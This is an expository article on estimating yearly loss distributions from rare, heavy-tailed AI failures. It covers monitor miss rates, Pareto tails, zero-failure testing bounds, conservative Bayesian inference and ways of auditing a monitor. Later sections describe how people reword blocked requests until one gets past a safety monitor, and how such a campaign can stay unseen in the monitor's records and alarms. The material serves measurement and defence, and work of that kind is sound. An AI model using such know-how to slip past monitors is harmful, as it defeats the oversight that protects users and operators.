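# Estimating the Loss Distribution from Rare, Heavy-Tailed Failures of AI Systems

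## From error rates to a distribution of losses

The loss distribution of an AI system gives the probability of each possible total cost of the system's failures over a period, usually a year. Insurers also work with loss distributions, and they have claims records to fit them to. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) dates the use of heavy-tailed formulas for large insurance losses to the 1920s. The operator of an AI system has much less data: some test results, a measured error rate for whatever safeguard catches bad outputs, and a rough idea of what a bad output costs when it gets through. Calculating a loss distribution from these is short work, and most of the difficulty comes from failures that are rare and occasionally extremely expensive.

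### What a monitor does

The safeguard is usually a monitor, meaning any classifier, model or rule that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags some of them as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, describes a monitor with two stages. A fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the response with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Two of the three models also have classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and can pause the answer while a separate check examines the content. Monitors are used alongside other safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI described its general approach as a combination of refusals trained into the model, classifiers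 around it, and detection after the fact.

A hypothetical deployment makes the possible outcomes concrete; every figure in it is invented. An assistant handles 10 million requests a month. Each request is one exposure, a unit in which a failure can occur. The base rate, the share of exposures that are truly harmful before the monitor acts, is 1 in 100,000, or 100 requests a month. The monitor's miss rate, the share of harmful exposures that it does not flag, is 5%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless exposures that it flags anyway, is 0.1%. A month then looks like this:

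| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 (caught) | 5 (missed) |
| Harmless | about 10,000 (false alarms) | about 9,989,900 (correctly passed) |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A person reviews each flag at a cost of $5, so false alarms alone cost about $50,000 a month.

When harm is this rare, accuracy, the share of all requests that a monitor sorts correctly, mostly measures how the monitor treats harmless traffic. The monitor here is 99.9% accurate. A monitor that never flags anything would get only the 100 harmful requests wrong, making it 99.999% accurate, so an operator who went by accuracy would switch the real monitor off.

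The miss rate does not have this problem, because harmless requests do not enter it. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in an evaluation set, so the miss rates were 5.2% and 19.4%. OpenAI made that set hard on purpose, with borderline cases from real traffic and synthetic examples, so neither figure is the share that the monitor misses in ordinary use. Even a perfect measurement in ordinary use would not be enough to estimate the risk in deployment, which also depends on how many harmful requests arrive and how much harm each miss does. At a 5% miss rate, the monitor would miss about 5 of 100 harmful requests a month but about 5,000 of 100,000, and five missed bank transfers can do more harm than five missed insults.

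### From a failure to a cost

Several things have to happen before a failure costs anything. The system produces something harmful, the monitor does not flag it, the unflagged output goes on to do harm, and the harm has a price. For one exposure, the expected loss is a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(miss, given failure) × P(harm, given miss) × average cost, given harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a three-factor version: the probability of failure, the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. They argue that existing risk frameworks concentrate on making models fail less and neglect the middle factor, which is the one that human approval, kill switches and monitors affect. The version above splits that factor in two, giving the monitor its own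 term.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, conditions each factor more strictly on the events before it. This matters most for the cost term, which has to be averaged over the failures that get past the monitor and do harm. These may differ from failures in general. If a monitor catches crude failures but misses subtle ones, the missed failures could cost more, in which case an average over all failures would be too low.

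Srivastava also distinguishes failure from harm. Someone may notice a missed failure and undo it before it hurts anyone, and a system can do harm while working as intended. *R-BED* calculates deliberate misuse separately, because the rate of attempts changes in response to the system and its controls. The hypothetical deployment assumes that the base rate is fixed, which suits accidents better than attacks, and that every missed failure does harm, which makes the third factor 1. If only one miss in five did harm, the number of costly events would drop by four fifths.

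Frequency is the number of harmful failures that get past the monitor in a given period. Its expected value, usually written λ, is the number of exposures in that period, N, multiplied by the probabilities. Here λ = 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 5 a month, or 60 a year, and the actual count will vary around that. Severity is the cost of one such failure, which is at least $10,000 in the example.

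An expected loss is an average over many periods or deployments, and it is easy to confuse with a loss that happened. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed software with a configuration error that reactivated dormant code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah use this sum as the expected loss in their equation and solve for the probability of failure. With a 0.9 chance that a failure does harm and a severity of $500 million, they get 0.98 per deployment, which they read as near-certain failure.

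That inference doesn't work because the left-hand side should be the average loss over all deployments of that kind, including those in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 such deployments and one loses $440 million. The average loss is then $440,000 per deployment, and the same equation gives a failure probability of about 0.1%. We can learn from one disaster how large a loss can get, but very little about how often to expect one.

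### Heavy tails

The cost is the hardest term to estimate because some quantities, unlike height, have no typical size. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares the tallest and shortest adults on record, at 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. It also compares the populations of American towns and cities. New York had 8 million people in the 2000 census and the smallest town in the comparison had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. Height is light-tailed, which means that extreme values become rare at least as fast as an exponential curve falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rare more slowly, and a single event can exceed all the others combined.

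The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. The chance that a cost X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^α, for x of at least x_min

where x_min is the smallest possible cost and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. The mean is α·x_min/(α−1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. (Newman's exponent describes the density curve and is larger by one, so his 2.5 is an α of 1.5 here.)

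The hypothetical deployment has x_min = $10,000 and α = 1.5, so the mean cost per missed failure is 1.5 × $10,000 / 0.5 = $30,000. Each tenfold increase in a cost threshold divides the share of misses above it by about 32, so about one miss in 32 costs more than $100,000 and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 million.

With this mean, the expected loss per request is 0.00001 × 0.05 × 1 × $30,000, or 1.5 cents. Over 120 million requests a year, that adds up to $1.8 million. False-alarm reviews add about $600,000 a year.

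Annual losses would rarely be close to that average, though. About four misses in five cost less than the $30,000 mean, and half cost less than about $16,000. By Charpentier and Flachaire's formula for the largest losses' share of the total, the worst 1% of misses account for 22% of the expected cost, and the worst 0.1% account for 10%. With 60 misses a year, one costing more than $1 million would occur about once in 17 years. In most years, the operator's average recorded loss would therefore look reassuringly low and leave out a good part of the risk. The operator also cannot follow the usual practice of quoting an average plus or minus a standard deviation, because the variance of a Pareto distribution is infinite when α is 2 or less.

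The largest loss on record also tends to keep growing as the operator records more misses, whereas measuring ten times as many people barely changes the height of the tallest. Newman's rough estimate of the largest value in a Pareto sample of n draws is the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. For 60 misses this is about $153,000, and for 600 misses, ten years' worth, it is about $711,000.

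The Pareto shape is an assumption, since nobody has shown that losses from missed AI failures follow it. Newman warns that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that some very skewed ones, such as the abundance of North American bird species, probably follow a different curve. The example uses the Pareto formula because it is simple and because a light-tailed alternative would make extreme losses negligible by assumption.

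### Measures of the tail

Risk managers summarise the largest losses in a distribution with two numbers. Value at risk, or VaR, is the level that losses stay at or below with a stated probability. A 99.9% VaR of $1 million means a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing more than $1 million. Expected shortfall, also called CVaR, is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, here the worst 0.1%, so it depends on how large the losses beyond VaR are. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, repeats the common criticism that VaR ignores the shape of the distribution beyond the cut-off.

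Charpentier and Flachaire give closed forms for the VaR and expected shortfall of a Pareto cost. At probability p, VaR is x_min·(1−p)^(−1/α), and expected shortfall is VaR times α/(α−1), or three times VaR when α is 1.5. The table shows both measures for the cost of a single missed failure, alongside those for an exponential cost with the same minimum and mean.

| Cost of one missed failure | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Exponential |
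|---|---|---|
| Mean | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of more than $100,000 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Chance of more than $1 million | 0.1% | about 3 in 10²² |
| 99.9% VaR | $1 million | $148,000 |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | $3 million | $168,000 |

These two cost curves have the same expected loss, but their chances of exceeding $100,000 differ by a factor of three, which a modest record of incidents might not reveal. A million-dollar miss is a realistic worry under one curve and practically impossible under the other. These figures are for a single failure, so estimating a year's total loss also requires the failure frequency. With Pareto costs, though, a very large total nearly always means that one very large loss occurred.

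A deployment can also improve the average while worsening the tail. Perrier gives the example of a warehouse that starts using an AI-driven robot for picking. He models most of the robot's performance on data from older machines but, with a small probability ε, replaces the ordinary outcome with a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. Typical picks may become faster or more reliable while rare disasters become more likely.

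Srivastava would allow VaR and expected shortfall only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Where none exists, *R-BED* calls for a stressed loss, the cost of a severe but plausible scenario with its assumptions listed and no probability attached. This is a reasonable default, but without a probability an operator cannot weigh a $5 million scenario against the yearly benefit of deploying, so it is useful to find out how far a distribution can be defended.

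### Three unknowns

The operator knows N from its logs and can choose the review budget. Three other inputs are uncertain, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

To estimate how often a system fails, we need to define which failures count and then sample realistic use. The sample must be large if failures are rare. OpenAI replayed past conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, write the final turn, and forecast that about 8.6 turns in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. This is nearly nine times the base rate in the hypothetical deployment, but most violations of a content policy presumably cost far less than $10,000.

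To estimate how often the monitor misses harmful behavior, the operator needs cases already known to be harmful. A log of alerts is a poor substitute. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on a monitor that OpenAI runs over its internal coding agents. In five months and tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task), about 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of which OpenAI's testers had planted, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. The operator can't tell from the alert count whether the system almost never misbehaves badly or the monitor misses the worst cases.

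Doubling the base rate or the miss rate doubles the expected loss, but the expected loss is more sensitive to the tail index, α. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the mean cost of a miss to $60,000, lowering it to 1.1 raises the mean to $110,000, and at 1 there is no finite mean. Values that low do occur. Newman's estimates for the intensity of wars and of solar flares both correspond to an α of about 0.8. An operator needs data on large losses to estimate α, but at 60 misses a year, the hypothetical deployment produces about two losses above $100,000 a year.

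## What tests without a failure can show

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical assistant tests it before launch on 10,000 requests drawn at random from realistic traffic. The operator switches the monitor off and pays people to read every answer, and they find nothing harmful. At the assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in a test of this size, so the observed failure rate of zero is not a good reason to believe that the expected loss is zero.

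### The rule of three

A clean test does rule out high failure rates. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance that n requests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The operator looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At 10 million requests a month, up to 3,000 could be harmful, thirty times as many as the example assumes. With a 5% miss rate and an average cost of $30,000 per miss, an expected annual loss of $54 million, instead of $1.8 million, would still be consistent with the test results.

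The operator needs about 3 million tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, and 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would average three failures in 300,000 tests and would have none only 5% of the time. For an even chance of no failures, the true rate has to be less than a quarter of the limit the operator wants to show.

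Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of autonomous vehicles, explain that 95% confidence in the classical sense means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. To claim that, the operator has to state what it believed about the rate before the test.

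### When a few tests fail

If the test turns up k failures, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which the two statisticians of that name published in 1934. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. Both ends are quantiles of a beta distribution:

lower = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1), upper = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

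Here B(q; a, b) is the value that a beta variable with parameters a and b falls below with probability q. The lower end is zero when k is zero.

| Failures in 10,000 tests | 95% interval, as harmful requests per 10 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3,700 |
| 1 | 25 to 5,600 |
| 2 | 240 to 7,200 |
| 5 | 1,600 to 11,700 |
| 10 | 4,800 to 18,400 |

The top row has 3,700 rather than the rule of three's 3,000 because the interval splits its 5% chance of error between two ends, while the rule puts all of it at one end.

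A single failure leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of more than 200. A test of 10,000 requests is also too small to give this operator an estimate close to the true rate, whatever the result. About one such test in ten would produce a failure, and the natural estimate would then be 1 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. The other nine would give an estimate of zero.

### Starting from a prior

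Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate p before the test, and updates it with the results. An assessor who claims to know nothing about p often uses the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which equals the classical limit for n + 1 tests without a failure.

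The same density gives a prediction. The chance that the next m requests all pass is the average of (1 − p)^m over it, which works out to

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is just over one half, so a system that has passed 10,000 tests has about an even chance of passing 10,000 more. The hypothetical assistant handles that many requests in about 43 minutes. Its chance of getting through a month without a harmful request is about 1 in 1,000.

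These numbers are pessimistic partly because the uniform prior gives a rate below 1 in 100,000 only a 1-in-100,000 chance before the test begins. Zhao and colleagues note that some regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior instead. It has more of its weight near zero, which lowers the 95% limit after a test without failures by more than a third, from 3/n to about 1.9/n. Both priors are conventional ways to represent ignorance, and the choice between them would hardly matter with thousands of observed failures.

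### Very high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

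Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the assessor cannot simply add the failure-free hours from before a fix to those after it.

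Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is a poor basis for an estimate. They also fitted a trend to the bugs found in an experimental program and extrapolated it to the required reliability. On that trend, finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

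They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. The hypothetical assistant is closer to this case than a flight computer, since its operator can run many copies at once and 3 million requests is only nine days' traffic.

Someone still has to decide whether each answer was acceptable, which Butler and Finelli say often takes much longer than running the software. At $5 a review, checking 3 million answers costs $15 million, more than eight times the deployment's expected annual loss. An automatic grader would be cheaper, but it would miss some failures. If it missed half of them, the limit after a test that found no failures would be 6/n.

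IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, still highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability through such testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought an assessor could demonstrate higher reliability by combining tests with other evidence, but not enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

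### Conservative Bayesian inference

The vehicle study, which Strigini also co-wrote, uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine the two kinds of evidence. An assessor can seldom justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, but may be able to justify one statement about the rate. The method uses a target rate ε, usually the developers' engineering goal, the assessor's confidence θ that the system meets that target, and a floor below which the rate cannot plausibly lie.

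In the vehicle example, a failure is a fatal event and exposure is measured in miles. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developers aim for a rate 100 times lower. The floor is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile rather than zero because a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved free of safety faults.

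Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the rate is below the required bound p. An earlier conference version, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), proves in three steps what this prior looks like. First, any admissible prior can be replaced by one with just three possible rates and the same final confidence. Second, removing the middle rate, which lies between ε and p, always lowers that confidence. The third step moves the remaining two rates to the values that minimize it.

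For a clean test, those positions are easy to understand. The probability θ sits exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, where the system violates the requirement by the smallest possible margin and so has the best chance of passing anyway. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

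Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

To claim that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident in the engineering goal, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident. By the formula, the two methods agree when this starting confidence, θ, is just under 50%, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles. At θ = 90%, the driving therefore only raises confidence from 90% to 95%. No amount of driving without a fatality can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, ε, because the assessor has offered no grounds for one.

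A single fatality greatly increases the number of test miles required. For a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile and a 90% prior, the formula gives about 186 million miles without a fatality. If one fatality occurs, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The requirement rises this much because the worst prior now has its favourable share at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a fatality is almost impossible, so one fatality is strong evidence against the system. The floor has no effect on the requirement when there are no fatalities.

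Updating a system can also require much more testing. Suppose a vehicle has driven the 69 million miles without a failure, and the company then releases a new version or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the new failure rate is no higher, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million failure-free miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did. AI developers replace models often, and showing that a new model is probably no worse than the last one may not reduce the testing it needs.

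The loss calculation needs an expected failure rate, and the worst-case prior for an expected rate differs from the worst-case prior for a bound. Zhao and colleagues warn that substituting one for the other gives optimistic results. Suppose we have 90% prior confidence that the base rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The worst-case prior for the expected rate puts the remaining 10% at a single higher rate, which depends on the number of tests. For 10,000 tests without a failure, that rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. This is high enough to raise the expected rate noticeably, but a system with that rate would pass all 10,000 tests about a third of the time.

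The table applies this to the hypothetical deployment, with the miss rate and average cost unchanged and the review of false alarms left out.

| Interpretation of 10,000 clean tests | Harmful requests a month | Annual loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0 | $0 |
| Worst expected rate, 90% prior confidence | 140 | $2.5 million |
| Expected rate, uniform prior | 1,000 | $18 million |
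| Worst expected rate, 10% prior confidence | 1,200 | $22 million |
| Classical 95% limit | 3,000 | $54 million |

The two conservative estimates of the loss differ almost ninefold solely because the assessor's prior confidence differs. The vehicle makers could base their confidence partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. It is hard to justify 90% confidence for a language model whose main safeguard is another learned model.

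### Tests that resemble one another

All of these formulas assume independent tests (apart from the allowance for updates), and test sets for language models often break that assumption. People write a template and vary the names and numbers in it, or they sample answers to the same prompt many times. Suppose that the 10,000 tests are 100 templates with 100 variations each, and that the outcomes of two variations on one template have a correlation ρ of 0.1. For clusters of size m, the variance of the failure count is larger than under independence by a factor of

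1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9

Dividing 10,000 by 10.9 gives 917, so the 10,000 tests provide about as much information as 900 independent ones. This raises the rule of three's upper bound from 3,000 harmful requests a month to about 33,000.

A variance formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures, but a simple mechanism leads to nearly the same figure. If some templates are bad and the assistant fails on one in ten variations of a bad template, the correlation is about 0.1. A hundred variations will almost certainly expose a bad template, so if the test finds no failures, all 100 templates were almost certainly good. Up to 3% of the templates in real use could still be bad. If a tenth of the requests that use those templates fail, the overall failure rate is 0.3%, or 30,000 requests a month.

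Extra variations of each template add very little information. With 1,000 variations per template, the test would have 100,000 requests but be equivalent to only 991 independent ones. Spreading the original 10,000 requests over 1,000 templates, with ten variations each, would make them equivalent to about 5,300.

The operator cannot estimate the correlation between runs from a clean test, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) treat the correlation as another unknown. In their model, the chance that a run fails depends on whether the previous run failed. In one example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every clean run adds confidence if the assessor is sure that the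 runs are independent, but if the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation, confidence rises at first and then falls as clean runs accumulate.

The fall in confidence makes sense because a very long run without failures can have explanations other than reliability. The system may be unreliable but have successes that come in long streaks, the tests may be easier than real use, or the checking procedure may overlook failures. In a vehicle example, Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than none would, because a failure followed by a success is evidence against endless streaks.

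If the system might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of collapsing. An assessor who is 70% sure that a system is faultless and assigns a 10% chance to positive correlation can never be more than about 87.5% confident. A simple reactor protection system could plausibly be faultless, but no one could seriously claim that of a language model.

### Tests and real use

The tests also have to resemble what users do. Salako and Zhao require each kind of case to appear in testing with the same probability as in operation. Engineers call the distribution of cases in operation the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability estimate for one environment into an estimate for another.

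The bound can be far too low if the tests miss even a small share of traffic. Suppose the 10,000 test requests leave out a type of request, perhaps in a rare language, that makes up 0.1% of traffic. If the assistant always fails on these requests, it causes 10,000 harmful failures a month, more than three times the rule-of-three bound. A deliberately difficult test set, like the one OpenAI used for its monitor, tends to overstate the failure rate instead, unless the operator knows how to reweight the results.

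What the operator records about a failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a vehicle's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can make two types of error: missing a danger or raising a false alarm. They compare an assessor whose log gives the type of each error with one whose log gives only the number of errors. Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference and start 90% confident that the engineering goal has been met.

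The two assessors need exactly the same amount of evidence until the monitor makes its first error, after which the amounts they need can differ greatly. In one case, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications before its first error. The assessor who knows the type of error then needs about 10¹³ more correct classifications to return to 95% confidence, a thousand times as many as the assessor who knows only the number of errors. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make one type of error, no amount of further evidence is enough.

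More detail makes the assessor more cautious here because it allows a more pessimistic prior, under which a reliable monitor would almost never have made the particular error that it made. An assessor who has only the error count cannot consider that possibility and is therefore too optimistic, even with a worst-case method. For logs that don't record error types, Salako and Muhammad propose working out the worst case for every possible split between misses and false alarms, then using the lowest confidence. If the hypothetical monitor's log recorded only "errors", it would mix the five misses a month with about 10,000 far less harmful false alarms.

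## Measuring how much a monitor misses

So far we have assumed that the hypothetical monitor misses five harmful requests a month. The operator would find this hard to check because its reviewers read only what the monitor flags. Each month they read about 10,000 flagged requests and confirm that 95 are harmful. The five misses are among the 9.99 million requests that nobody reads.

Social media platforms have the same difficulty. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Recall is one minus the miss rate. A platform can measure precision by checking a sample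 of flagged posts, but to measure recall it must also search the unflagged posts. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million reader comments from news sites, which people had already labelled for toxicity. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones.

### Auditing unflagged traffic

One way to estimate how much a monitor misses is to have people read a random sample of unflagged requests. Suppose the operator pays $500,000 to have 100,000 requests read. With five misses in 9.99 million unflagged requests, the sample will contain 0.05 misses on average, so about 19 in 20 such audits will find none.

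If an audit finds no misses, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 3 misses per 100,000 requests, or about 300 in the month. At that limit, with 95 harmful requests caught, the monitor would miss 300 of 395, or 76%, and the expected annual loss would be $108 million instead of $1.8 million. If the audit happened to find one miss, the estimate would be 100 a month, 20 times the true number.

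Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, explain why recall takes so many more labels than accuracy. If people label n requests drawn at random, the estimate of an accuracy A has a variance of A(1 − A)/n, but the estimate of a recall R has a variance of roughly

R(1 − R)/(nε)

where ε is the base rate. Only the harmful requests in the sample say anything about recall, and there are about nε of them. To estimate the hypothetical monitor's recall of 95% with a standard error of two percentage points, the operator needs about 119 harmful requests. Finding that many at random takes about 12 million labels, more than a month's traffic.

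An audit of unflagged traffic measures the share of unflagged requests that are harmful, here about 1 in 2 million. Wei and colleagues call the corresponding share of visible posts the false negative rate, but it differs from the miss rate as defined here. The audited share falls whenever harmless traffic grows, even if the monitor gets no better. It is more convenient for the loss calculation, because multiplying it by the number of unflagged requests gives the frequency of misses, but the operator needs the miss rate to predict what happens when the base rate changes.

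### Planting harmful cases

The operator can also write harmful requests, send them through the monitor and count how many get past. Suppose it plants 100 and the monitor misses five. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the miss rate then runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. To turn this into a number of misses in real traffic, the operator needs only the number of catches, which its reviewers already know:

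misses = catches × miss rate / (1 − miss rate)

If the monitor catches 95 of the 100 planted cases, the interval corresponds to 1.6 to 12 misses a month, or an expected annual loss of $0.6 million to $4.3 million. The 100 planted cases have apparently narrowed the estimate far more than an audit of 100,000 requests. A thousand planted cases with 50 misses would narrow the interval for the miss rate to between 3.7% and 6.5%.

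The intervals apply to real traffic only if the monitor misses planted and real cases at the same rate. Suppose the planted set leaves out one kind of request that makes up a fifth of real harmful traffic. If the monitor misses half of those requests and 5% of the rest, its true miss rate is 14%, which is outside both intervals. The intervals account only for chance variation in which cases the operator wrote, so adding more cases of the same kinds would narrow them without correcting this error.

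Miss rates vary a lot between kinds of harm. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) mixed material from ten harm categories, one at a time, into traffic screened by Llama-Guard-3, an off-the-shelf safety classifier. The classifier missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of the harmful material, depending on the category. At those rates, the hypothetical monitor's 95 catches would imply between 11 and 66 misses a month, so the mix of categories in a planted set could change the estimate sixfold. Some of this spread may come from the labels, because a language model labeled the items as harmful or not, and its labels did not always match the human labels for the same data.

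Real cases would be more convincing than invented ones, but the operator's supply of them is biased because the monitor caught nearly all the harmful requests the operator knows about. Planting reworded versions of those requests mostly tests whether the monitor can recognise requests similar to ones it has already caught. Cases found in other ways, such as through complaints or incident reports, are better, though people complain only about harm they notice.

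### People who adapt to the monitor

A monitor that misses 5% of harmful requests can still let most determined people succeed, because someone whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If the monitor misses each attempt with an independent probability of 5%, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Once a wording works, the person can reuse it and share it, and the monitor's miss rate on that wording may be close to 100%.

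The operator may see no sign of this in its records. Suppose a group finds a wording that always gets past the monitor and sends it 100 times in a month. Misses rise from 5 to 105 and the miss rate from 5% to 52.5%, but the monitor still catches 95 requests. At the same average cost per miss, the expected annual loss rises from $1.8 million to almost $38 million. Repeating the original test of 100 planted cases would still give a miss rate of about 5%.

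Sandoval and Topcu tried to detect shifts of this kind without human labels. They trained two small linear models, called probes, on the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict was wrong, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones. An unusual number of doubtful verdicts set off an alarm, after which the operator would pay for a few hundred labels and update the probes. In the test, the share of traffic from a new harm category rose steadily from zero towards 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs in which nothing changed.

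In the hypothetical deployment, 11.5% of traffic is more than a million requests a month. The group with the successful wording sends 100 requests, so an alarm with that sensitivity would be far too insensitive to detect it. Sandoval and Topcu also took their harm categories from an existing data set, and nobody was trying to evade the classifier or the probes. They also ran several campaigns in succession, treating each one as part of normal traffic once the probes had been updated. In two of the five sequences, the last campaign set off no alarm.

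To test how well a monitor works against attackers who adapt, the operator could pay testers to get a specified harmful result past it, let them learn from each block, and record how many succeed within a given number of attempts. This gives a success rate per attacker. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the monitor. It would also need to estimate how many such attackers there are, which is one reason to calculate misuse separately from accidents, as Srivastava does.

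### Sampling by the monitor's score

Almost all the requests labeled in a random audit are plainly harmless. Many monitors score requests and flag those above a threshold, so an operator can focus the audit on requests that scored just below it. Survey statisticians have two standard ways to do this without biasing the result.

Stratified sampling starts by sorting the unflagged requests into bands by score. People label a random sample from each band. The operator then multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the size of its band and adds up the results:

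estimated misses = Σ N_h × k_h/n_h

Band h contains N_h requests. People label n_h of them and find that k_h are harmful. Because the sample within each band is random, the estimate is correct on average even if the scores are poor, though poor scores make it noisier.

Suppose three of the five hypothetical misses scored just below the threshold, one in the middle and one near zero. The operator again pays for 100,000 labels.

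| Score band | Requests | True misses | Labels | Misses found, on average | 95% limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 3 | 10,000 (all) | 3 | – |
| Middle | 990,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.03 | 99 |
| Near zero | 8,990,000 | 1 | 60,000 | 0.007 | 450 |

This audit finds three misses where a random one would probably find none, and its estimate is as precise as that of a random audit with 2.7 times as many labels. But in 96 months out of 100 it finds only those three. If the sample includes the miss that scored near zero, that request counts as 150 misses and the estimate jumps to 153. The upper limit on undetected misses in the lowest band is also worse, at 450 compared with 300 after the random audit, because fewer labels went to that part of the traffic.

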